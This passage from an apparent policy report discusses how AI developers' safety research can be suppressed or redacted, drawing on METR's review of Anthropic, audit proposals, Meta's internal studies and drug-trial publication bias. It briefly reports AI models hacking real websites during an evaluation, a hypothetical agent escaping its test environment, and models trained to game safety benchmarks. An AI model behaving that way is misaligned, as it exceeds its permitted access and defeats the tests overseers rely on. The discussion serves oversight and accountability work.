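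Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's post, and used it to remove a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR freely published its main conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the redacted evidence hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to withhold.

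Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up. The risk of speeding up other labs is a serious reason, because publishing a research method that doubles the pace of development could intensify the race that Amodei wants to slow. But publishing it could also lose Anthropic its lead, so the company had a commercial motive for the same redactions. Readers cannot tell whether the danger justified a particular redaction or whether it mainly protected the business.

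### What readers can still conclude

Readers can be fairly confident that Anthropic did not dictate METR's conclusions, because METR kept control of its methods and published a disagreement with the company. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had also read the private version of the risk report, so it could compare that version with the public one.

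Every published benchmark estimate in the table is above 1, so development on measurable tasks probably did speed up, but readers can't determine from these figures alone whether the increase was slight or close to threefold. The narrower estimate of about two and the claim that AI caused most of the increase both depend partly on evidence that readers can't see. For both, readers must trust METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR acknowledged. Even METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine the hidden evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

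A redaction right over "any non-public information" is too broad. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so a company could cut almost anything as long as the evaluator could disclose that the company had made cuts. METR's work began two months before Anthropic announced the embedded team, and that team's terms may be narrower. A contract could instead list the permitted grounds for redaction and send disputed cuts to a neutral reviewer, like the one researchers need for their own papers.

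Each redaction could also have an end date. A benchmark score for an unreleased model may help competitors, but much less once the company has released that model or a better one. METR could then publish the score, and readers could check whether its earlier judgement was reasonable. Details of a training method might need to stay secret for longer.

### The case for publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argued for a higher standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), six weeks before the redacted assessment appeared. She accepts that outsiders must trust an evaluator not to lie, but argues that they should be able to read the evidence and reach their own view without having to trust the evaluator's judgement on hard scientific questions.

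Cotra argues that people know very little about the risk of losing control of AI. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine its developers, and a good score on a safety benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark. Companies' safety claims are also too vague for an auditor to prove or disprove. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to spend less effort verifying those claims and more effort producing new evidence, by proposing ways a model could be dangerous and testing them.

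In her view, publishing that evidence would have three benefits. AI companies could learn from one another, which is socially and legally difficult in private because they are competitors. Scientists outside the industry could help write safety standards. They have much to lose from a catastrophe and less to gain from faster progress than employees do, so they might strike a different balance between safety and speed. Other experts could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get credit for hiring a friendly evaluator.

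Cotra does not expect complete openness. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code, and she thinks a careful reader can still interpret the findings about as well as she can. The assessment of Anthropic did not meet this standard, because a reader could see METR's reasoning but not much of the evidence behind it.

The strongest objection is that a company may show an auditor less if it expects most of the evidence to be published. Anthropic might have refused to share the training measurements, leaving METR to rely on public benchmarks. A report based on secret evidence can be more accurate than one whose evidence is public but leaves out the best data. The company's board and a regulator could also receive the full version, so that someone outside management could check the parts the public can't see.

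Secrecy is a bigger problem in AI audits than in financial audits. Investors accept an accountant's short opinion on a company's books because detailed standards determine what the accountant must check and what counts as an error. AI auditors have no comparable standards, so two competent evaluators could reach different conclusions from the same data, and readers need to know more than the auditor's conclusion. Transluce likewise writes of its own pilot that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public transparency.

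### A proposal for regular audits

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue for relying more on auditors in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). They define frontier AI auditing as a process in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information rigorously check a leading developer's safety and security claims and practices. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, now works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits.

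Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone is not enough because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Public documents rarely state the exact conditions of a test or show whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. An auditor with access to training records, staff and decisions about computing power could check both. The audit should also cover the whole company, because a model may pass its tests while the company secures it poorly or uses it internally without enough supervision.

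The proposal includes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. At the highest, they can rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best existing practice at level 1 and want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon. At level 2, auditors would have more access, rely less on the company's word, and examine its risks more broadly. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

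Stating an audit's level explicitly would keep readers from treating a narrow audit as approval of the whole company. For example, a Transluce report on OpenAI's alignment tests could be excellent without covering the company's security or its handling of complaints. An auditor who relied on documents DuPont handed over would probably have missed the company's measurement of PFOA in cord blood, since DuPont left it out of its answer to EPA.

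An audit's conclusions would expire when the conditions they depended on changed. If an auditor concluded that a chatbot was safe with a filter switched on, that conclusion would lapse when the company changed the filter. Automated checks could detect such changes, with deeper reviews after a serious incident or a new release. Matters that change slowly, such as how executives make decisions about safety, would need a thorough audit only periodically.

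To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues would require them to disclose their financial ties and to wait before taking a job at a company they had audited, or before auditing a company they had worked for. OpenAI's pilot also has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for an auditor who offered easier terms. Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors. It would have government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies.

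Several of the proposal's many co-authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain work and influence from such a system. These co-authors also know better than most people what companies refuse to share. Not every co-author endorses every claim.

The proposal does not specify how to pay for the audits, although Brundage and colleagues consider it urgent to find an alternative to payment by the audited company. Every large developer could, for example, pay into a common fund that the oversight body would use to hire and assign auditors. No company could then reward a friendly auditor with another contract or dismiss a strict one. A developer could still refuse to cooperate unless a law required it to give the auditor access.

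## Rewarding companies for looking for harm

An auditor with full access to a company's files can still find only the research that somebody did. Publication rights, archives and audits could therefore backfire, because executives who can no longer hide a bad result may decide not to look for one.

### Why ignorance can pay

The argument has five steps:

1. Some harms are slow or scattered, and often only the company has the data to detect them.
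2. People who sue over such a harm must prove that the product caused it.
3. If the company never studies the question, that proof usually doesn't exist.
4. If the company does find harm, its own study can become the proof, and having studied the question carefully earns it little protection.
5. A company that considers only its own costs will therefore avoid the question, especially if it expects the answer to come out.

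Suppose no one has yet tested the invented chatbot on medicines, and its maker thinks there is a 30% chance that it gives dangerous advice about them. A study would cost $1 million and would find the fault if there is one. If the fault became public, lawsuits and lost customers would cost the company $100 million. Without a study, outsiders would have a 5% chance of proving the fault if it exists.

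| What the company does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| No study | $1.5 million |
| Study, with a 20% chance that a bad result comes out | $7 million |
| Study, with a bad result certain to come out | $31 million |
| The same, but the law cuts the cost of a disclosed fault by 75% | $8.5 million |
| The same, but the law removes that cost entirely | $1 million |

Safeguards that guarantee disclosure more than quadruple the cost of the study for the company, while the cost of not doing it stays the same. Even with a 75% discount, doing the study would cost more than skipping it unless outsiders became much better at finding faults themselves, with a chance of success above about 28%.

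These figures leave out what a company saves by fixing a fault before it hurts more people, which could be a great deal. They also leave out employees who want to know whether their product is dangerous. Companies do study harm, so the argument describes a pressure on them and doesn't predict what every company will do.

### Wagner's case against the courts

The legal version of the argument comes from *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, by the law professor Wagner (1997). Wagner argued that American courts gave chemical makers "immunity for ignorance" and imposed a "penalty for knowledge".

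The immunity came from the rules of proof. Scientists cannot answer some questions about a chemical, such as exactly how a result in rats applies to people, and other questions remain open only because nobody has paid for the research. Courts put the burden of proof on the injured person for both kinds of question, although the manufacturer could have answered many of the second kind. Few victims could pay for animal studies, and by 1987 the government had tested only 308 substances for cancer in animals.

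Companies were penalized for doing the research. Some states protected a manufacturer whose testing had been "state-of-the-art", but plaintiffs could often sue in a state that didn't. A jury might also decide that the testing had fallen slightly short, and the company's own results would then help the plaintiff. Regulators could make things worse, because a company that reported a worrying result could expect orders for more tests or limits on sales, while one that reported knowing nothing would probably escape attention. Wagner (2004) later made this point about regulation at length, adding that companies with a lot at stake also invest in discrediting public research.

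Wagner's main evidence was that no toxicity research existed for more than 80% of chemicals on the market. That fits the theory, but testing costs money and attracts few customers, so companies might skip it even if nobody could sue them. Wagner acknowledged that nobody appeared to have measured how liability rules affected testing for long-term harm.

Wagner limited the argument to harms that appear long after exposure and could have many causes, so it applies to some AI harms better than others. If a chatbot tells a man to stop taking his medicine and he collapses the next day, the transcript links the advice to his collapse. Loneliness after two years of heavy chatbot use is much more like a cancer with many possible causes.

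AI companies also find it harder to stay ignorant of harm than chemical makers did. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that technology products routinely collect user data, so the companies that make them may come across signs of harm without looking for them. To stay ignorant, an AI company has to avoid examining logs it already has.

### Meta after the 2021 leak

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal documents that included research on how Instagram harmed teenagers' mental health. After newspapers reported that the company, now called Meta, knew of the harm, a coalition of state attorneys general investigated it (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The coalition sued Meta in 2023. An executive at another company could easily conclude that Meta's mistake was to do the research.

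Some Meta staff say the company drew a similar conclusion about children in virtual reality (VR). Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe documents that four staff members gave to Congress. The four reported that lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data on children using VR headsets, to avoid trouble with regulators. They also said Meta had deleted and edited evidence of harm. Meta replied that any such deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in 2025 about limits on this research.

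Privacy was a real concern because federal law restricts collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent, and the states accused Meta of breaking that law. But Meta could have studied children whose parents agreed. Its staff had worried since 2017 that children were lying about their ages to use VR products meant for older people, so the company had good reason to find out what was happening to them.

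The allegations fit the theory of chosen ignorance, as does the District of Columbia judge's finding about legal advice on research into teenagers. They don't show how many studies Meta abandoned, or whether it would have treated the research differently without Haugen's leak.

### Project Mercury

Meta had stopped one study of harm before Haugen's leak. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes the study, a 2020 project code-named Project Mercury, in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen examined what happened when people deactivated Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. These details come from internal documents that school districts obtained while suing Meta and other social media companies.

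The districts allege that Meta then called off further work and blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company. One employee disagreed, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". The districts also accuse Meta of lying to Congress about what it knew, according to Fast Company.

Meta denies that it stopped the study because of the results. In posts quoted by LegalReader, its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the study was a pilot meant to find out whether researchers could overcome "expectation effects". People who give up Facebook believing it is bad for them may report feeling better whatever its actual effect. Stone said that the pilot hadn't solved this problem and "that is the reason this study did not continue". ThePrint's *US filings allege Meta shut down internal research* (2025) also reports Meta's position that the method was flawed.

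Stone's criticism is scientifically reasonable, because a study of quitting Facebook can't include a placebo. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues explain that such studies can also underestimate harm, because harm that builds up over years is unlikely to disappear during a short break. A single week-long pilot could not settle the question.

A flawed pilot is usually a reason to design a better study. Meta could have asked people beforehand what they expected and compared those who thought quitting would help with those who didn't. It could also have published the pilot and explained the flaw. If the researchers had registered in advance how they would judge the pilot, outsiders could now check Stone's explanation. Meta did begin to look for harm in Project Mercury, but it allegedly stopped at the first unwelcome result, before the evidence became strong.

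### What the 2026 cases cost Meta

A Los Angeles jury found Meta to blame in a case about young people's addiction to social media, and the company appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). That month, a Florida teenager dropped a similar case days before trial. Meta was the only defendant left because YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled, Constantin reports in *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (2026). In October, Meta settled with another teenager during a trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

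In the largest case, Meta settled with the states for up to $17.1 billion on August 26, eight days after the trial began. Roughly $5 billion of that depends on whether Meta's competitors accept similar terms (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). The judge approved the deal the same day, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026). AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) puts the potential total at about $18 billion, including a separate agreement with Texas. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement did not resolve the school districts' claims, so it left the dispute over Project Mercury open.

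Jackson (2026) notes in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that the deal will cost Meta about three months' profit. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told Jackson that Meta had faced "the risk of more damaging internal evidence becoming public". If she is right, Meta's own research made the settlement more expensive, and settling kept some of that research from becoming public.

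The states accused Meta of misleading the public as well as designing harmful products. The accusation of deception would have been much harder to make against a company that had published its findings, or one that had never done the research. The settlement does little to remove that advantage of not doing research. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists time limits for teenagers, an independent auditor and a ban on misleading claims about safety features, but no duty to study harm. The auditor can see raw data and internal documents to check that Meta complies. Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

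### A duty to test

The most direct remedy is to make ignorance illegal. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must test it first, but makers of most other chemicals have had no such duty. Wagner cites a 1984 study by the National Research Council that compared how much researchers knew about each kind of product:

| Product | Share with enough data for at least a partial assessment of health hazards |
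|---|---|
| Food additives | 95% |
| Pesticides | 94% |
| Drugs | 92% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 62% |
| Unregulated chemicals | About 10% |

Companies have reasons besides the testing rules to study drugs and pesticides, which they design to affect living things. Those reasons apply less to food additives, so the rules probably account for much of the gap. But the rules did not guarantee good research. The council also criticised the quality of testing on regulated products and found that companies had skipped required tests.

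A duty that applies only after a regulator has found signs of danger is much weaker. To order tests under the 1976 chemicals law, EPA needed evidence that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that many people would be exposed to it, and existing data had to be inadequate. By 1989, according to a government review that Wagner cites, EPA had received complete test data for only six chemicals.

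For AI, a law could list questions that a developer must answer before releasing a widely used model, such as how often it gives dangerous medical advice. The law would have to set a minimum size for each test, since a test with 1,000 questions would probably miss the chatbot's fault. An outside laboratory could choose the test questions, and the regulator would receive the results whatever they showed.

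The test itself would be cheap. A run of 10,000 questions with 20 answers each uses about 600 million tokens, which would cost $6,000 at an assumed $10 per million. If doctors spent three minutes on each of 5,000 answers at $150 an hour, their work would add $37,500. Delay would cost a large developer far more. A small developer might struggle to pay for dozens of such tests. A study of loneliness or dependence could outlast the model it was meant to assess, so the law could let companies finish such studies after release and require the studies to cover several versions of the product.

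Companies could abuse the duty by doing only the listed tests and then telling a court that the government had approved their product. They could also train a model to do well on those tests. Passing the tests should therefore not protect a company from claims about harm that the tests didn't cover or that the company had reason to suspect.

Courts could create a similar duty without a list. Wagner (2022) argues in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* that liability rules should make companies investigate widespread harm they have chosen not to learn about. For example, if a chatbot's maker had skipped an obvious test, a judge could presume that the chatbot caused an injury and let the maker try to prove otherwise. Companies that avoided testing would then be more likely to pay damages. The presumption would need limits, because many tests seem obvious only after an accident.

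### Lower penalties for prompt disclosure

A list of required tests cannot include dangers that nobody has thought of. EPA adopted an audit policy in the 1990s to encourage companies to look for violations themselves. If a company finds a violation through regular checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly, EPA can waive the punitive part of the fine. EPA can reduce that part by 75% if the company found the violation some other way but meets the other conditions. EPA can still collect whatever the company gained by breaking the law, and the policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm.

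EPA had already offered a deal in 1991 to companies that had failed to report studies under section 8(e). Companies that joined searched their files and paid a fixed sum for each late study, up to a maximum. The programme brought in thousands of studies. Such terms can be cheap for companies. In a later settlement, 3M paid an average of about $6,200 for each unreported study, while the maximum fine in DuPont's case was $27,500 for a single day's delay.

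These programmes show that lower penalties can get companies to report old studies. They are much weaker evidence that companies will start new ones, because a company with nothing in its files had nothing to report and no fine to avoid. The 1990s deal also left the reporting rules unclear enough that it later weakened EPA's case against DuPont over drinking water.

An AI regulator could waive fines if a company reported a serious fault within 21 days of finding it, warned users and fixed the problem. The government would lose some revenue and would need people who could read the reports. By 2000, 3M alone had given the US Environmental Protection Agency more than 1,300 studies. With that many submissions, a company could hide one alarming result among hundreds of trivial ones, so each report should begin with the measured rate of harm and the number of people exposed.

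A company might also keep a finding secret for years and disclose it only when a journalist called. To prevent this, the 21 days should start when the result enters the company's archive, where a dated hash would reveal any delay. The discount should no longer be available once a whistleblower, reporter or opposing lawyer has exposed the fault.

Most importantly, the deal should reduce only fines. If it also cancelled injured users' claims, a company could release a dangerous product, report the fault on time and leave its customers to pay for the damage. Judging by the earlier figures, preserving those claims makes disclosure less attractive. A fair compromise would be to exempt the company from punitive damages but still require it to compensate the people it hurt.

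### Protected reporting

Aviation regulators have long had a related problem with individuals. Other pilots need to hear about it when a pilot nearly lands on the wrong runway, but the pilot may lose a licence by admitting it. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons.

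The FAA cannot use these reports to punish the people who send them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. Someone who files within ten days can also usually avoid a fine or suspension for an unintentional violation, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. NASA has received well over a million reports, which have revealed many hazards. The reports cannot be used to measure how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to file them.

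An AI version could collect near misses from staff at every developer. An engineer might report that an agent had escaped its test environment because someone set the permissions wrongly. Other companies could then check for the same mistake within days, without waiting for a polished public report. A few analysts and a website would cost little compared with training a large model, though the office would need strong protection against hackers.

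Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, where thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft. A report could identify the company if only its model behaves in the way described. The office could combine several similar incidents before publishing, or hold back technical details until the fault no longer existed. It could send urgent warnings privately to the other developers before publishing them.

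The system would not suit managers' deliberate decisions well. An engineer who sets a permission wrongly needs protection to speak freely, but executives who cancel a safety test to meet a launch date should not escape punishment by filing a report. Companies might also send every embarrassing study to the office and then claim that no court could see it. The law could prevent this by protecting the report and its writer's identity while leaving the original logs, transcripts and test results open to regulators and courts.

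## Testing whether the safeguards work

A company can adopt every safeguard described so far and still suppress an unwelcome result, because staff may ignore a rule or evade it. To learn whether the safeguards work, someone has to compare what the company found with what it told people.

### Comparing studies started with studies published

The best-known comparison of this kind concerns antidepressants. A drug company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in an application to sell a drug. The protocol must specify the methods in advance. The company later submits its raw data, and FDA statisticians reanalyse it. The FDA therefore has a list of these trials and its own assessment of each one, whether or not the results are published in a journal.

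In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used these records to check 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. They searched for a journal article on each trial. When they found none, they asked the drug's maker, eventually by certified letter.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive anyway | No article |
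|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. Published articles covered 51 of the trials, and 48 of those (94%) appeared positive. In the trials behind the 11 misleading articles, the drug had failed on the main outcome named in the protocol. Nine of the articles left that outcome out, and two gave it less prominence than a better result.

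Selective publication also made the drugs look stronger. Effect size measures how much better patients did on the drug than on the placebo, relative to how much patients' scores vary. It was 0.31 across all 74 trials. For the published trials, it was 0.37 by the FDA's figures and 0.41 by the journals'. So roughly 0.06 of the exaggeration came from missing trials and 0.04 from how the articles reported the rest. On a depression scale where patients' scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, the average benefit over placebo would be about 2.5 points in the FDA's records and 3.3 in the journals.

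All 12 drugs still beat the placebo when Turner and colleagues combined each drug's trials. Their comparison measures how much evidence doctors were missing, but they could not tell whether companies had held papers back or journals had turned them down. They also excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so they probably counted as unpublished some trials that had appeared in print. They checked only whether the drugs worked, not whether the articles hid harms.

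According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, the share of trials that went unpublished ranged from none for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 67% for bupropion. There were only about six trials per drug on average, so a high share is a reason to question a drug's maker but doesn't prove that the company behaves worse than others.

The FDA keeps these records for new drugs too, so researchers can repeat the test. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated it, comparing newer antidepressant trials with the older ones. A single comparison can reveal a problem, but researchers need a series of them to find out whether new rules have reduced it.

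Nobody can do this for an AI company, because no outsider has a list of the studies it started. Suppose a company had run 74 safety evaluations with the same results as the antidepressant trials. Outsiders would see 51 papers, 48 of them reassuring. They would not know about the other 23 evaluations and could not spot the 11 papers in which the company had swapped one outcome for another.

A register would list the company's evaluations, and an auditor could check it for gaps against the company's computing logs. If a tenth of the logged runs were missing from the register, a random sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. To catch altered studies as well as missing ones, someone outside the research team would also have to check each result against the registered plan, as the FDA does.

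### Comparing private and public versions

METR compared the private and public versions of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. One of the differences it found was about the speed of Anthropic's progress.

Anthropic's policy treats a dramatic speed-up as an early warning. Cotra (2026) sets out the two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Overall progress must be at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation must be a plausible cause, rather than, say, more computing power.

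The public report said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private one was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

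Hence the disagreement over the warning threshold, which METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed.

The public sentence was not false, since 1.97 is less than two. But nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell those two numbers apart, so a firm "not yet" reassured readers more than the evidence justified. SiliconANGLE quotes the public report as also saying "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. A careful reader could learn from this that Anthropic had become less sure, but not that it considered a crossing plausible.

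According to Cotra, Anthropic had said by early November, in the filing for its share offering, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra did not work on METR's assessment of Anthropic or see the unredacted text. She reads the published text as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

A company can also make a result look better by changing the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic rewrote two thresholds between its risk reports. The threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to the August report, Anthropic's models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

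Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the new weapons wording a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other scenarios. He also argues for allowing changes, because a company that could never loosen a rule would write only loose ones. Anyone comparing two reports should therefore also apply the old thresholds to the new results and ask the company to justify the difference.

METR's comparison was part of a much larger project. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the project took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included around fifteen interviews. One person can compare two versions of a report in a week or two, listing every passage that differs and marking those that would change a reader's conclusion.

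### Numbers to count, and how to game them

A company could publish five numbers every year. Each is easy to manipulate unless someone checks it against other records.

| Number | How a company could game it | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Days papers spend in review | Start the clock late, or leave out papers still waiting | Start from the first full draft in the archive, and list the papers still waiting |
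| Cuts, by stated ground | Make one enormous cut, or call everything an information hazard | Count the words removed, and have the neutral reviewer confirm each ground |
| Studies stopped | Call them "paused", or reject them as proposals | List proposals too, and count any study that has been idle for 90 days |
| Concerns raised and resolved | Discourage complaints, or close cases without fixing anything | Ask the people who complained whether they agree |
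| Departures from safety teams | Move people to other teams, or pay them to leave quietly | Include transfers, and let an outsider interview those who leave |

The company should publish the longest review delay along with the median, because the median can hide the one case that matters. If nine papers each spend 20 days in review and a tenth paper spends 400, the median is still 20 days.

The number of cuts a company makes to a review means little unless readers know what the reviewers had access to. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under terms that let Anthropic veto it or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing. Two weeks later, it removed from another team's review most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the pace of research. This difference doesn't show that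 the arrangement with a veto was better, because Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the internal risk report, while the other team had seen extensive private data, so there was much more to cut. An evaluator should publish the number of cuts together with what it had access to and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material, as METR did in November.

Knowing the subject of a redaction also helps. The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]", so readers can count the redaction but can't tell from the entry what the appendix covered.

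The count of stopped studies should include work by outsiders. For example, METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety research and making models more capable. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached any conclusion.

A high number of recorded incidents or complaints can be a good sign. Mowshowitz describes an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records. A company that never searched would have recorded fewer incidents. Similarly, a rise in complaints may mean that staff have started to trust the complaints channel.

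Departures are the hardest number to interpret because safety teams are small. If each member of a team of 20 has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, the team will lose three or more people in about one year out of three by chance alone. Interviews with the people who left are more useful than the total. The company should also count job offers to its auditors. METR disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a member of METR's assessment team, who declined, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed that member's work.

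### What a public scorecard can show

Outsiders often use scorecards to compare AI companies quickly. One is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Six experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators, using evidence the institute gathered from public documents and a survey of the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C-.

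Three of the indicators cover whether the company has published its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The index is good at revealing missing documents. For example, it showed that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. A company can publish a missing document within a week, and outsiders can easily check that it has.

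The grades are less useful. Anthropic received an A- for governance and accountability without having published its policy, while OpenAI received a C-. That category also covers lobbying and company structure, so the grades could mislead a researcher wondering where it is safest to report a problem. The institute averages the experts' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see where the experts disagreed.

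None of the 33 indicators specifically covers publication rights, data retention or the number of studies a company has stopped. The panel could read a policy and look at a company's known record, but it could not find a complaint that never became public. One indicator also rewards companies for answering the institute's survey, and the answers come from the companies themselves. The evidence dates from before July 2025, so the grades don't reflect OpenAI's dismissals in 2026 or the embedded evaluators.

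### A procedure for outsiders

A journalist, investor or regulator could judge a company in six steps:

1. Ask for the list of safety studies the company has started, and compare it with what the company has published. If there is no list, record the company as untested, not as having passed.
2. Ask which outsiders have read the private versions of its reports, and whether they may describe the differences.
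3. Compare this year's thresholds with last year's, and apply the old ones to the new results.
4. Ask for the five numbers for the past three years, with the rules for counting them.
5. Read the contracts that researchers, departing staff and auditors sign. The published policy may promise more than the contracts do.
6. Interview former staff and auditors whom the company did not suggest.

A company that refuses to provide any of this may have a good reason, such as protecting someone who complained. The final judgement should still state which steps the company prevented.

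### A procedure for the board

Directors can see the private records, so they can run tests that outsiders can't:

1. Choose three studies at random from the archive, including one that someone stopped. Follow each from the raw data to what the board heard about it.
2. Have internal audit trace 30 evaluation runs from the computing logs to the register.
3. Have someone who wrote neither version of the risk report list the differences between them.
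4. Meet several safety researchers without executives in the room, and choose them by lot.
5. Once a year, have internal audit send an invented warning through the normal channel, and time how long it takes to reach the board.
6. Record which of its powers the board used that year, and why it left the others unused.

An auditor could invent a fault, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice about medicines, and ask a researcher to report it. If the warning reaches the board after 40 days with "dangerous" changed to "incomplete", the directors learn where the channel fails without anyone getting hurt. The auditor must reveal the test before anyone delays a real release or warns the public. Staff will learn to recognise invented warnings if they all look alike.

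The last step matters because a power may not protect anyone if it is never used. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August risk report, and recommends that it do so next time. The trust may have judged that METR's reviews were enough, but others could assess that judgement if the trust published its reasons.

### Testing the safeguards on the older cases

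A rougher test is to ask what each safeguard would have done in the drug and chemical cases at the time. The judgements in this table are counterfactual, except for the two entries marked "did fail".

| Case | What would probably have exposed it | Stage and date | What would probably have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthroid | A publication right, with a paid legal defence | Publication, by January 1995 | Registration alone, because it would have revealed a missing result but not what it was |
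| Paxil, Study 329 | Registered outcomes that the journal checked | Publication, 2001 | A publication right, because the named authors defended the article |
| Vioxx | An independent monitoring committee for the longer trial | Internal warning, 2001 | Registration of main outcomes, because deaths were not the main outcome |
| Trasylol | A duty on contractors to send safety results to the regulator | Report to authorities, before the September 2006 meeting | A publication right with a 30-day review, because the meeting came too soon |
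| Vinyl chloride | A duty to report that also bound outside researchers | Report to authorities, 1972–73 | An internal whistleblower channel, because managers already knew |
| PFOA | An auditor who could see medical records and interview plant staff | Data, 1981 | The legal duty to report (did fail) |
| PFOS | An archive that let company scientists find the old animal studies | Analysis, 1997–99 | A warning to the chief executive (did fail) |
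| Glyphosate | Saved drafts with their edit history, open to the journal's editor | Write-up, 2000 | Registration, because it would not have shown who wrote the review |

The Trasylol entry is among the strongest, because the professor who led the study told the FDA, and the agency warned the public within days. A duty to report would only have made him do it sooner. The entry for Study 329 is also fairly strong, assuming the journal would have compared the article with the registered outcomes. Without that comparison, doctors would have had to rely on regulators' files. *Perspectives on the Efficacy of Antidepressants for Child and Adolescent Depression* describes a review that added six unpublished studies, obtained through Britain's medicines regulator, to five published ones.

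The vinyl chloride entry is the weakest. Cesare Maltoni worked in Italy, so an American reporting duty might not have bound him, and a company could ignore such a duty, as DuPont later did for 20 years. The PFOS entry depends on whether Kris Hansen would have searched the archive. She had good reason to, but her managers might have restricted her access when they took the research away from her.

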